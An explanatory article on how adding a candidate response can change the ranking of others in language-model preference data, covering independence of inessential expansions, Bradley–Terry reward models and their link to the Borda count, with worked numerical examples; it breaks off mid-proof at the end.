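# What adding a candidate response does to the ranking of the others: independence of inessential expansions and menu-dependence in preference data

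## Preference data and the three ways a new response can change a ranking

Independence of inessential expansions is an axiom of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Suppose a group has ranked some options and someone adds another. If no member considers the new option better than their current best or worse than their current worst, and no member's preferences among the old options have changed, the axiom requires the group's ranking of the old options to stay the same.

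The options in a ranking can be candidates, films or budgets, but for developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, they are mostly pieces of text. A judge, who may be a person or another language model, compares two or more responses that models have given to the same prompt, which is a user's question or instruction. Developers use these preferences to train models, and leaderboard operators use them to rank models. In both settings, people keep adding options. A company releases a model, or a researcher puts a fifth response beside the four already on the screen. Sometimes the order of the old options then changes, and whether anything has gone wrong depends on how the change came about.

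### How judges state their preferences

The simplest format is a pair. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, a visitor types any prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models side by side, and votes before the site reveals the models' names. The visitor can vote that the left response is better, that the right one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad (Chen, Zheng and Zhu 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose pairs because they saw no easy way to get a crowd of strangers to grade by one standard, while anybody can pick the better of two responses. By August 2024 the site had logged about 1.8 million votes on 129 models.

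Other collectors show more responses at once. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to judge responses for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A contractor first rated each response from 1 to 7, then ranked all four to nine responses to the prompt. This saved time because a ranking of four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields thirty-six.

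Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, used ratings instead. They asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to write a prompt and rate up to four responses on one screen, using a slider for each that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Such ratings can be turned into a ranking, and they also show how far apart the responses were, which a ranking alone does not. If a model failed or took longer than thirty seconds, its response was dropped and the participant rated a smaller menu (the set of responses that a judge sees together).

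The judge can also be a language model. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score responses to 63,967 prompts. For each prompt, they drew four models from a pool of 17 and showed GPT-4 all four responses at once, reasoning that the responses would serve as reference points for one another and keep the scoring consistent. (GPT-4 also gave each response an overall score, reading that response alone.) This is a reasonable argument for a larger menu, but if responses serve as reference points, one response might also change how GPT-4 scores another.

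Whatever the format, the data are often converted to pairs, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, print an example from PRISM. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, which is the preferred response. The participant had up to four responses on the screen when rating these two. The pair leaves out any other responses, so a reader can't tell from it whether they influenced the choice.

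### From preferences to scores

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, called the reward. In the usual sequence, as Liu and colleagues describe it, developers fit a reward model to the judges' comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that get a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. A leaderboard doesn't need a reward model, and gives each language model a single score based on its votes across all prompts.

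Behind both there is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is the basis of the most common objective for training reward models, and Chiang and colleagues adopted it for Chatbot Arena. The model gives each option one score, s. It then sets the log-odds that A beats B (the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) equal to the difference of their scores:

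log [ P(A beats B) ÷ P(B beats A) ] = s(A) − s(B)

Suppose C has a score of 0 and B a score of 0.69. The gap of 0.69 corresponds to odds of 2 to 1, so B beats C two times in three. If A beats B three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is 1.10, so A's score must be 1.79. The gap between A and C is then 1.79, which corresponds to odds of 6 to 1, so the predicted chance that A beats C is about 86%, even though nobody has compared them. Adding the gaps, which are log-odds, multiplies the odds (3 × 2 = 6), hence the name "product rule". Adding 10 to all three scores would leave every prediction unchanged, because the predictions depend only on the gaps.

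Real votes do not quite obey the product rule. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compares Llama 3 70B with Llama 3 8B on Chatbot Arena. The two models' results against the same other models imply that the larger should win 60.3% of the time, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 direct votes that ended with a winner. Choice theorists have expected something like this since 1960, when Gerard Debreu described a choice between two recordings of the same piece of music. The recordings have most of their qualities in common, so a listener has only small differences to judge by, and the better recording wins more reliably than its general appeal would suggest.

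Nobody in that data saw a third response, so a third response did not cause the misfit. But the misfit means that adding a model may change the gaps between the others' scores. When one score per model cannot reproduce the results for every pair, the fitting procedure picks the scores that make all the votes together most probable, and a new model's votes may change those scores. If the product rule held exactly, then with enough votes the gaps between the old models would be the same whichever new models were added.

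A second complication is that judges disagree, and not always because one of them is mistaken. The 3,603 people who ranked responses for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) were told to follow their own preferences, values and interests, so two of them can rank the same two responses in opposite orders without either being wrong. Fitting a single score to each response therefore acts as an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many judges' preferences into one ranking. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard method resolves these disagreements implicitly, as if it were only averaging away noise.

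An aggregation rule's menu is the set of options it ranks together, which can be much larger than any judge's menu. For example, a voter on Chatbot Arena sees two responses, but the leaderboard ranks all the models it lists.

### Three conditions that share a name

Several different conditions have long shared the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives". The article *Global independence of irrelevant alternatives and Condorcet choice function* uses a version from 1985 and cites a 1973 paper by Ray for earlier ones. With preference data, it helps to distinguish three conditions.

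Kenneth Arrow's condition on aggregation rules requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains. If no judge changes their ranking of A and B, the collective ranking of A and B must not change either, whatever happens to C and D. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can meet this condition while also handling every possible set of individual rankings, respecting unanimity and preventing any one person from dictating the result.

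Luce's choice axiom requires that a single chooser's odds of picking A over B not depend on what else is on the menu. Suppose a judge offered only A and B picks A two times in three. If C is added and takes 40% of the choices, the axiom requires the remaining 60% to split two to one as before, with 40% of all choices going to A and 20% to B.

A chooser who obeys Luce's axiom on every menu also obeys the product rule on pairs. The Llama votes are therefore evidence against the axiom if one treats all of Chatbot Arena's voters as a single chooser. They don't show that any particular voter breaks it, because a crowd with mixed tastes can violate the product rule even when each member obeys it. Votes on pairs can't confirm the axiom either, because a judge's choices between two responses might fit Bradley–Terry perfectly and still violate the axiom once a third is added. Bakshi and colleagues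 likewise say that Chatbot Arena's votes test the product rule and that testing the axiom takes larger menus.

Independence of inessential expansions is a condition on aggregation rules, like Arrow's, but a weaker one, so a rule can violate Arrow's condition and still satisfy it. It applies only to inessential additions, which leave every judge's best and worst options unchanged. If the new option becomes the best or worst for even one judge, the addition is essential, and the axiom allows the ranking of the existing options to change.

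### Three routes from a new response to a new ranking

**The judge route.** A judge's preference is menu-dependent when their choice between two responses changes with the other responses on the screen. For example, a shopper leans towards a £20 kettle over a £40 one until the shop puts a £90 kettle beside them. The £40 kettle now looks sensible and the £20 one suspiciously cheap, so the shopper prefers the £40 kettle.

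Independence of inessential expansions assumes that each judge's preferences among the old responses stay the same when a new one is added. Menu-dependence doesn't violate the axiom, because the axiom doesn't apply when those preferences change. An aggregation rule that reflects the new preferences in its ranking is working correctly. Menu-dependence may well still be a problem for anyone who wants to know which response is better.

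Judges also change their preferences when no response has been added. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but it illustrates why a reversal after an addition is evidence of menu-dependence only if reversals are more common with the addition than without it.

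A judge's standards can also change while their preference between two responses stays the same. Chen and colleagues followed fourteen pairs of unchanged models on Chatbot Arena and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. They attributed the increase to voters expecting more as better models came out. But across the much larger set of unchanged pairs they studied, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

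A new response can change a ranking through the rule that combines people's preferences. Five friends choose a film by Borda count, in which a film gets one point from each friend for every film that friend ranks below it. Three of them prefer the comedy to the thriller, two prefer the thriller to the comedy, and all five put the musical last. The comedy wins by 8 points to 7. Then somebody suggests a western, which the three comedy fans place between the thriller and the musical, and the two thriller fans place between the thriller and the comedy. The thriller now wins by 12 points to 11, although nobody has changed their mind about the old films and nobody ranks the western first or last. This is the case that independence of inessential expansions forbids.

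The example is relevant to language models. Halpern and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, given unlimited comparisons and a reward that can take any value for each response.

**The data route.** A tennis club ranks its members by the share of matches they have won, and Ana is just above Ben. A beginner joins. Ben is free on the same evenings and plays most of the beginner's matches, so his percentage rises above Ana's. Nobody plays better or worse than before, and the club computes the ranking the same way, so the order changed only because of who played whom.

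Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, give this as a reason not to rank language models by average win rate. Bradley–Terry scores account for the strength of opponents, though only as well as one score per model can express it. The mix of pairings on Chatbot Arena also changes. Chiang and colleagues designed its sampling to favour the pairs where one more vote would reduce uncertainty most. These tend to be pairs with few votes, such as those involving a new model. To compensate, their method gives less weight to votes on pairs that the site shows often, so that the scores approximate what equal sampling of all pairs would have produced. This correction is sensible, but "all pairs" includes the new model's pairs, so the scores being approximated change when a model joins. Training data have the same weakness. Stanford University's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, warns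 that collectors may oversample longer or more controversial responses and so unintentionally change the rule by which training combines the judges' preferences.

Adding a single response can change a ranking in all three ways at once. A fifth response on a ranking page like the one Ouyang and colleagues used gives the judge more to look at, increases the number of pairs from six to ten, and gives the aggregation rule another option to place. If the first four responses then come out in a different order, nobody can tell why from the order alone. Chatbot Arena is easier to interpret in one respect. A voter sees two responses however many models have joined, so a new model cannot influence a vote between two existing models by appearing beside them. It can still change which pairs voters see and the scores that best fit all the votes together.

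## What the axiom says and what it implies

The western changed the film ranking because the Borda count uses only the order in which each friend places the films. Independence of inessential expansions comes from *On relative egalitarianism* (Sprumont, 2012), which stated it for judges who rank gambles between options as well as the options themselves. A judge's ranking of gambles shows how strongly the judge prefers one option to another, which the order of the options alone does not.

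### Lotteries, utilities and the formal axiom

A lottery assigns a probability to each option on the menu, and the probabilities add up to 1. "A for certain" and "A with probability 0.6, otherwise Z" are both lotteries. A judge has von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences if each option can be given a number, its utility, such that the judge always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of the options' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

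These numbers are not unique. Doubling all of a judge's utilities, or adding 10 to each, leaves the judge's preferences among lotteries as they were, so it means nothing to say that two judges both give an option a 7. Sprumont therefore rescales each judge's utilities so that their worst option on the menu scores 0 and their best scores 1:

normalised utility of A = [u(A) − u(worst)] ÷ [u(best) − u(worst)]

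A normalised utility of 0.6 means that the judge is indifferent between the option and a lottery that gives their best option with probability 0.6 and their worst with probability 0.4. If a judge is indifferent among all the options on the menu, the formula divides by zero, so Sprumont sets all their utilities to 1.

An aggregation rule takes a menu, together with each judge's preferences over the lotteries on it, and returns a collective ranking of those lotteries. Preferences about options off the menu play no part. But the rule may rank A and B one way on a small menu and the other way on a larger one, and the axiom restricts when it may do so:

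Suppose new options are added to a menu, and each judge ranks the lotteries over the old options as before. If no judge finds any new option better than their best old option or worse than their worst old option, the collective ranking of those lotteries stays the same.

A clone of somebody's favourite is an inessential addition, because the definition allows ties. A new option can also be inessential even when one judge considers it nearly the best and another nearly the worst.

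### Why only normalised utilities can count

The axiom only forbids a rule from reacting to certain additions, which sounds modest. Combined with one mild condition, however, it settles almost entirely what information a rule can use. The condition is Pareto indifference: if every judge is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be too. Sprumont's central lemma is that a rule satisfies both conditions exactly when it ranks lotteries by their lists of normalised utilities, with one number per judge. In symbols, for judges 1 to n,

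A ranks at least as high as B ⇔ (u₁(A), …, uₙ(A)) ≿ₛ (u₁(B), …, uₙ(B))

where each u is a normalised utility and ≿ₛ is some ordering of such lists. The subscript S stands for the set of judges who are indifferent between everything on the menu. The ordering may depend on who those judges are, but on nothing else.

Such a rule satisfies the axiom. An inessential addition changes no judge's best or worst option, so every old option keeps its normalised utilities. A judge who was indifferent between all the old options remains indifferent after the addition. The rule therefore applies the same ordering to the same lists of normalised utilities, and the ranking of the old options stays the same.

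The converse is harder to prove. Sprumont first shows that the names of options cannot matter. If a menu of A, B and Z gains duplicates A′, B′ and Z′, and every judge is indifferent between each option and its duplicate, the addition is inessential, so the group ranks A and B as before. By Pareto indifference, A′ ties with A and B′ ties with B, so the group ranks A′ and B′ in the same order as A and B. If the originals are then removed, the ranking of A′ and B′ must stay the same, because putting the originals back would be an inessential addition.

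The main step merges two menus, keeping all the normalised utilities as they were. Suppose two judges' normalised utilities are (0.7, 0.4) for A and (0.2, 0.9) for B, and that C and D, respectively, have the same lists on a completely different menu. Each judge's best option on either menu scores 1 and their worst scores 0, so each menu's options are an inessential addition to the other. Every judge is indifferent between A and C, because their lists are the same, and likewise between B and D. If the group prefers A to B on the first menu, it must therefore prefer C to D on the second, regardless of how many other options there are or what they contain.

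The same argument rules out cycles. Suppose one list ranks above a second on some menu, and the second ranks above a third on another. The third cannot then rank above the first on any menu, because merging the menus would produce a circular ranking, which an aggregation rule never returns. Sprumont uses a theorem of Kotaro Suzumura's to extend these comparisons to a complete ordering.

Merging also shows why wholly indifferent judges are an exception. If a judge is indifferent between everything on a menu, their best option is also their worst, so any added option they like more or less than the rest is essential. Two menus therefore can't be merged this way if a judge is wholly indifferent on one and has preferences on the other. The axiom therefore allows an odd rule that adds up the normalised utilities when every judge has a preference but compares only the lowest ones when some judge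 has none.

### An addition that changes nothing and one that reverses the order

Suppose five annotators judge three responses, A, B and Z. Three annotators value them at 1, 0.6 and 0, and the other two value them at 0.5, 1 and 0. We rank the responses by adding up their normalised utilities, a rule economists call relative utilitarianism. A scores 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 4, and B scores 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 1 = 3.8, so A ranks first.

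Someone adds a response D, which the three value at 0.8 and the two at 0.3. D lies inside everyone's existing range, so nobody's scale changes. A still scores 4 and B still scores 3.8, and adding twenty more responses like D wouldn't change those scores.

Now suppose the new response is W instead, which the two annotators value at 0.2 and the three at −1. The value −1 means that each of the three would be indifferent between getting Z for certain and tossing a fair coin between A and W. W is now their worst option, so their scale runs from −1 to 1, and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 moves B from 0.6 to 0.8.

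| Menu | Response | Each of the three | Each of the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, Z, with or without D | A | 1 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| A, B, Z, with or without D | B | 0.6 | 1 | 3.8 |
| A, B, Z and W | A | 1 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| A, B, Z and W | B | 0.8 | 1 | 4.4 |

B now ranks first, although no annotator has changed their mind about A and B. The axiom permits this reversal because W is a new worst option for three of the annotators. For those three, the difference between A and B is now a smaller share of the gap between their best and worst options, while for the other two it is the same share as before.

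Any response that the three annotators value below −0.2 puts B ahead, so W need not be as bad as −1. Anyone who wants B to win can therefore add such a response without changing anyone's mind, and the axiom does not prevent this.

### Adding up utilities or protecting the least satisfied judge

The lemma doesn't specify how to compare two lists of normalised utilities. Sprumont's own rule, relative egalitarianism, uses leximin, which compares the lowest number in each list, then the second lowest if those tie, and so on. In the annotator example, A's lowest number is 0.5 and B's is 0.6, so B ranks above A. After W is added, B's lowest number is 0.8 and B still ranks above A. The two rules both satisfy the axiom, but they disagree about A and B even before W is added.

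Sprumont proved that relative egalitarianism is the only rule that satisfies five axioms, including independence of inessential expansions, the Pareto principle, anonymity and separability. The Pareto principle requires the group to rank A at least as high as B if every judge does, and strictly higher if at least one of them strictly prefers A. Anonymity requires the group ranking to stay the same if judges swap preferences. Separability means that a judge who is indifferent between two lotteries has no influence on how the group ranks them, whatever else that judge prefers.

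The fifth axiom, preference for compromise, is the controversial one. It applies when every judge strictly prefers one of A and B to the other, but the judges disagree about which is better. C is a compromise if each judge finds it strictly better than the option they like less and no better than the one they like more. The group must then rank C at least as high as A or at least as high as B. This is a strong demand because C can be a very poor compromise. Suppose one judge values A at 1, B at 0 and C at 0.1, while the other values A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.1. Relative egalitarianism ranks C first because its lowest value is 0.1, while the lowest value for both A and B is 0. Relative utilitarianism adds the values and ranks C last, with a total of 0.2 against 1 each for A and B.

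Relative utilitarianism violates only one of the five axioms, preference for compromise. It satisfies independence of inessential expansions because it uses only normalised utilities, which inessential additions do not change.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, also derive relative utilitarianism from almost the same independence axiom. They require that removing an option leave the ranking of the others unchanged if each judge is indifferent between that option and some lottery over the rest. For a judge with von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences, such a lottery exists exactly when the removed option lies between the best and worst of the rest. Their other conditions are anonymity, a Pareto condition, Arrow's requirement that preferences about options off the menu not matter, and the requirement that the group's own ranking of lotteries obey the von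 Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If there are at least 2n + 4 conceivable options for n judges, the only rule that satisfies all these conditions ranks options by the sum of the judges' utilities, each normalised on the menu.

The choice between the two rules therefore depends on whether a group should treat chance as an individual does, and has little to do with new options. With the two opposed judges above, relative utilitarianism ranks choosing B and tossing a coin between A and B equally, since both score 1. Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen objected to this feature of utilitarian rules in general, because the coin gives each judge a chance of getting their favourite. Relative egalitarianism ranks the coin toss higher. But a group that ranks two options equally and strictly prefers a coin toss between them to either one cannot have von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences, so it has to give up the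 condition that Peitler and Schlag use.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Collective decisions under uncertainty*, study rules that use several sets of weights for the judges. Each rule calculates the weighted sum of normalised utilities under each set and keeps the lowest sum. With one set of weights the rule is utilitarian, and with every possible set the result is the lowest normalised utility. The rules between these two also satisfy independence of inessential expansions.

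The axiom contributes the 0–1 scale to Sprumont's theorem. Without the axiom, a judge's satisfaction with a lottery could be measured in other ways, such as by the share of all lotteries on the menu that the judge does not consider better. Applying leximin to those shares satisfies the other four axioms. But the shares depend on everything on the menu, so adding an option in the middle can change them.

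### Why a weaker axiom is not enough

Dhillon and Mertens (1999) had earlier derived the utilitarian rule in *Relative Utilitarianism* from a weaker condition, independence of redundant alternatives. An option is redundant if there is a single lottery over the other options that every judge considers equally good. With an inessential addition, the matching lottery can differ from judge to judge.

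The two opposed judges value A at 1 and 0, respectively, and B at 0 and 1. An option worth 0.5 to each is redundant, because tossing a fair coin between A and B is just as good for both. An option C worth 0.9 to the first judge and 0.5 to the second is inessential but not redundant, because its utilities add up to 1.4, while those of any lottery between A and B add up to 1.

Dhillon and Mertens wanted a replacement for Arrow's condition that lets strength of preference matter. How strongly a judge prefers A to B can be seen only when the judge compares them with something else, such as a lottery involving a third option, and Arrow's condition excludes those comparisons. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example with two opposed judges and a third option worth the same amount to each, between 0 and 1. Under Arrow's condition, the collective ranking must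 be the same whether that amount is 0.01 or 0.99. Brandl thinks it reasonable for the third option to come last when the amount is near 0 and first when it is near 1. Relative utilitarianism gives this result, with the change at 0.5.

Independence of redundant alternatives is easier to accept than Sprumont's axiom, but it is too weak to replace that axiom in the merging step, because the options on one menu usually aren't redundant when added to another. It is enough for the step in the lemma about names, because duplicates are redundant.

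Sprumont shows by a counterexample that independence of redundant options cannot replace the axiom in the five-axiom theorem. The rule in the example finds the lottery with the largest product of normalised utilities, raises each judge's utilities to a power equal to that judge's utility from this lottery, and then applies leximin. Adding a redundant option leaves the powers unchanged because it does not change which lists of utilities are available, but adding an inessential option can change the powers.

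Suppose the same two judges have only A and B on the menu. A fair coin flip between A and B gives each judge 0.5, which yields the largest product, so the rule raises each value to the power 0.5. Lottery P gives A with probability 0.4 and otherwise B, while lottery Q gives A with probability 0.65 and otherwise B. P is worth 0.4 and 0.6 to the two judges, which become 0.63 and 0.77. Q is worth 0.65 and 0.35, which become 0.81 and 0.59. The rule ranks P above Q because P's lower value, 0.63, is greater than Q's, 0.59.

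We now add C, which is worth 0.9 to the first judge and 0.5 to the second and is neither judge's best or worst option. C has the largest product, so its values become the judges' powers. P's numbers are now 0.44 and 0.77, and Q's are 0.68 and 0.59, so Q ranks above P. With two judges, this rule satisfies the other four axioms and independence of redundant alternatives, so that weaker condition cannot replace independence of inessential expansions. Sprumont left open whether it can with three or more judges.

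The weaker condition is enough for Dhillon and Mertens because they, like Peitler and Schlag, require the group to have von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences. This requirement rules out leximin and adding up utilities raised to different powers.

### Whether there is a good reason to accept the axiom

Sprumont sees no "compelling ethical reasons" to insist on the axiom. He defends it mainly as a convenience, because it means that only fairly radical changes to the menu affect the ranking. He calls the restriction to additions that leave everyone's best and worst options unchanged "somewhat ad hoc", though natural and hard to avoid. Bargaining theorists have used a similar restriction since Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's work in 1975.

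Kurata and Nakamura are more confident. They describe two people with opposite preferences between two outcomes, and a society that treats those preferences as balancing each other. If both people rank a new outcome second, they see no reason for society to change how it ranks the original two.

This seems right when the judges' utilities are known. In the annotator example, we already know that three annotators put B 0.6 of the way from Z to A, so learning that they put D at 0.8 adds nothing about how much they prefer A to B. It is less convincing when only rankings are known, because a judge who puts six responses between A and B probably sees a bigger difference between them than a judge who puts none there. Peitler and Schlag note that Donald Saari and Eric Maskin have both relaxed Arrow's condition to let the comparison of two options depend on how many others lie between them. But that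 number also depends on who chose the menu. Six near-copies of one response, all ranked between A and B, would add six to the count but would be very weak evidence of how far apart A and B are.

The case for letting essential additions matter is stronger. Sprumont starts with two judges who have opposite preferences between A and B. Treating both judges and both options equally means ranking A and B equally. Sprumont then adds C, which the first judge ranks below both A and B and the second ranks above both. B is now each judge's second choice, while A is one judge's favourite and the other's worst option, so a group that values compromise has good reason to put B above A. An axiom that ruled out this change would prevent the group from ever acting on that reason.

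Peitler and Schlag give a more extreme case, from a 2021 paper by Pearce. Four of five children prefer plan X, under which they get 1,001 toys each, to plan Y, under which they get 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness, which Y would cure and X would not. If X and Y are the only options, normalisation gives each child a utility of 1 for the plan they prefer and 0 for the other, so X wins by 4 to 1. Suppose there are also four plans under each of which a different one of the first four children dies. Each of those children now has a utility of 0 for the plan under which they die, and getting one toy fewer barely lowers their utility for Y. X still scores 4, but Y scores close to 5, so Y wins.

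The ranking on the two-option menu was clearly the bad one, and the essential additions corrected it. The normalisation caused the problem because it treats the distance from worst to best as equally important for every judge, including a judge who has seen only trivial differences. Kurata and Nakamura defend it as one reasonable way to compare people whose utilities have no common unit, since it measures how satisfied each person is relative to the best available outcome. That defence holds if the menu contains options that matter. But when the menu has only two nearly identical responses, a judge who barely cares about the difference counts as much as one who cares a great deal.

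Peitler and Schlag offer a second rule, which normalises each judge's utilities over a fixed set of all conceivable options, whether or not they are on the menu. Adding an option from this set to the menu never changes the ranking of the others, even if it becomes someone's worst option on the menu. In the annotator example, if W belongs to the fixed set, B ranks above A whether or not anyone has shown W to the annotators. However, the ranking depends on preferences about options that are not on the menu, and somebody has to decide which options belong in the set.

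### Checking the axiom when the data are only rankings

Votes and rankings do not reveal the utilities that the lemma uses. An annotator who ranks A above B above Z might value B at 0.95 or at 0.05. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask whether the annotator prefers B for certain or a lottery between A and Z, and repeat the question with different probabilities. The usual formats for collecting preferences do not include such questions. The sliders in the PRISM dataset come closer, since one can rescale each participant's ratings to run from 0 to 1, but this assumes that a slider position of 60% corresponds to a utility of 0.6.

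The ordinal version of the axiom applies to responses instead of lotteries. If every judge ranks the old responses as before and no judge has a new best or worst response, the collective ranking of the old responses stays the same. One can check this by taking a set of complete rankings, deleting a response that nobody put first or last, and applying the aggregation rule again. The judges ranked the responses only once, so any change in the collective order of the others comes from the rule. One vote per person on a single pair is not enough for this check, because it doesn't show whether a new model's response would have been that voter's best or worst among all the responses being ranked.

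Such responses may be hard to find when there are many judges. If each judge ranked five responses at random, a given response would have a 60% chance of avoiding first and last place on any one list. The chance of avoiding both on every list is about 8% with five judges and 0.6% with ten. Real judges agree more than random rankings would, but in a large group someone will rank almost any response last.

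The ordinal version is also much harder for a rule to satisfy. Suppose all the judges agree on which response is best and which is worst, but disagree about three or more in between. Any response added between those two is inessential. The ranking of two middle responses must therefore be the same whether or not the other middle responses are on the menu, so it can depend only on how each judge ranks those two. This is Arrow's condition applied to the middle responses. Arrow's theorem then implies that a single judge dictates their order under any rule that meets this condition, handles every possible set of rankings, always returns a ranking and respects unanimity.

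The argument fails with lotteries, because removing the other middle responses leaves the best and the worst on the menu, so each judge's utilities on the scale between them stay the same. Rankings alone don't record strength of preference. Counting first places satisfies the ordinal version, since an inessential addition never takes a first place from another response. But it treats two responses that nobody ranks first as tied, even if every judge prefers the same one, so it does not respect unanimity. Breaking ties by one chosen judge's ranking would fix this, but that judge would then count for more than the others.

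Every rule for rankings that respects unanimity and treats all judges equally will sometimes change how it orders the other responses when someone adds a response that is nobody's best or worst. A better formula therefore could not fix the Borda count's failure with the film ranking without giving up something else. Rules can still differ in how often the order changes and how large the changes are.

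## How a ranking can flip when no judge changes their mind

The reversal in the Borda example also matters for reward models, because if we replace the films with responses, the Bradley–Terry model reverses the order of the same two options.

### Five annotators and one extra response

Three annotators rank response A above B and B above Z. Two rank B above A and A above Z. These rankings match the friends' rankings of the comedy, the thriller and the musical, so the Borda count puts A ahead of B by 8 points to 7.

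Someone adds a response D. The three annotators who prefer A to B place D between B and Z, and the two who prefer B place it between B and A. D is nobody's best or worst response, and three of the five annotators still prefer A to B. But B now leads by 12 points to 11, as the thriller did. All five annotators rank B above D, so B gains five points. Only three rank A above D, so A gains three and loses its one-point lead.

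Now suppose the same five annotators all vote on every pair, and we fit Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. Z loses every vote, so the fit keeps improving as Z's score falls, and no finite score is best. In the limit the model predicts Z's results perfectly, so we can leave Z out and fit the others.

Without D, A beats B by three votes to two, and A's score is 0.41 higher, the natural logarithm of 3/2. With D, the best fit puts B's score 0.31 above A's and D's score 1.24 below A's. These scores predict the following results:

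| Pair | Votes | Actual share for the first response | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3–2 | 60% | 42% |
| A against D | 3–2 | 60% | 78% |
| B against D | 5–0 | 100% | 82% |

The model now predicts that A will lose to B, although A won the vote between them both times. No set of scores could match all three results. If A is a little better than B, and B always beats D, the product rule implies that A should always beat D. A doesn't always beat D, so the fitted scores are a compromise, and they put B first.

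### Why Bradley–Terry follows the total number of wins

At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If the model predicted too few wins for A, raising A's score would improve the fit, and if it predicted too many, lowering A's score would.

When every pair gets the same number of votes, the predicted share of wins for a response with score t, added up over all the responses, is

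W(t) = σ(t − s₁) + σ(t − s₂) + … + σ(t − sₘ)

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts a difference in scores into a chance of winning, and s₁ to sₘ are the fitted scores. The sum includes an imaginary contest between the response and itself, which adds one half. With that term included, W is the same function for every response. It rises as t rises, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

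When every annotator votes on every pair, a response's total number of wins is also its Borda count, because it gets one win from each annotator for each response that the annotator ranks below it. In the example, A has six wins and B has seven, not counting the five each has over Z. The margin over a particular opponent affects the order only through these totals.

Halpern and colleagues, who give a version of this proof, trace the equation between predicted and actual wins to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. Zermelo and several later authors assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. Under that assumption, the reversal could not happen with enough data, because the product rule would hold and adding D would not change the gap between A and B. The equation matters more when the model is wrong, as it usually is when annotators disagree.

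Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result for that case. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or the instructions the judge was following. If developers pool comparisons made in different hidden contexts and fit a single Bradley–Terry score to each response, the scores rank the responses by Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate, unrestricted score for each response. It also includes a small penalty on large scores, which keeps the score of a response like Z finite.

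They checked the theorem on artificial data in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number. An option of 0.8 or more was worth double its number in one hidden context and nothing in the other. The two contexts were equally likely, so every option's average value was its own number. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, not the average value. By Borda count, 0.9 ranks level with 0.4, though its average value is more than twice as high. This is because 0.9 is worth nothing in half the comparisons, where it loses to every option below 0.8.

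Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, extended the test to a trained language model. They simulated five people with a favourite colour, three preferring blue to red and two preferring red to blue. They then added green, which the first three ranked last and the other two ranked between red and blue. Under Borda scoring, red then gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. For each set of colours, the team generated 2,048 comparisons, fitted a reward model, and trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to earn a high reward. The trained model almost always answered blue when there were two colours and red when there were three.

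This is good evidence that the Borda result holds under ordinary training on a limited sample, at least with three possible answers and no penalty for moving away from the original model. The change in ranking does not violate independence of inessential expansions, because Green is a new worst option for three of the five people, which makes the addition essential. Maura-Rivero and colleagues were testing Arrow's stronger condition, which forbids the change. Our example with D violates both conditions.

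### What happens when responses share a scoring formula

A real reward model computes every response's score from features of the text, using the same formula, instead of fitting each score independently. A change that raises one score therefore usually changes others. The shared formula lets the model score responses that nobody has judged, but it also means that the Borda result holds only approximately and that some of Borda's good properties disappear.

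One of those properties is unanimity, which requires X to rank above Y if every judge prefers X to Y. Borda always satisfies it, because X gets at least as many points as Y from comparisons with each of the other responses, plus a point from every judge for beating Y. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that Bradley–Terry can break unanimity when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. So can any method that chooses the weights by minimising a convex penalty for disagreeing with judges, provided the penalty never falls as the disagreement grows. Hinge loss, which is also common in machine learning, is one such penalty.

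The proof uses near-copies. Suppose each response has two features, with values (2, 1) for A, (1, 1) for B and (0, 0) for C. A majority of judges rank A above B and B above C, and the rest rank them in the opposite order. The votes split the same way between A and B as between B and C, so the best Bradley–Terry fit makes the two gaps in score equal. It can do this by giving the first feature a positive weight and the second a weight of zero.

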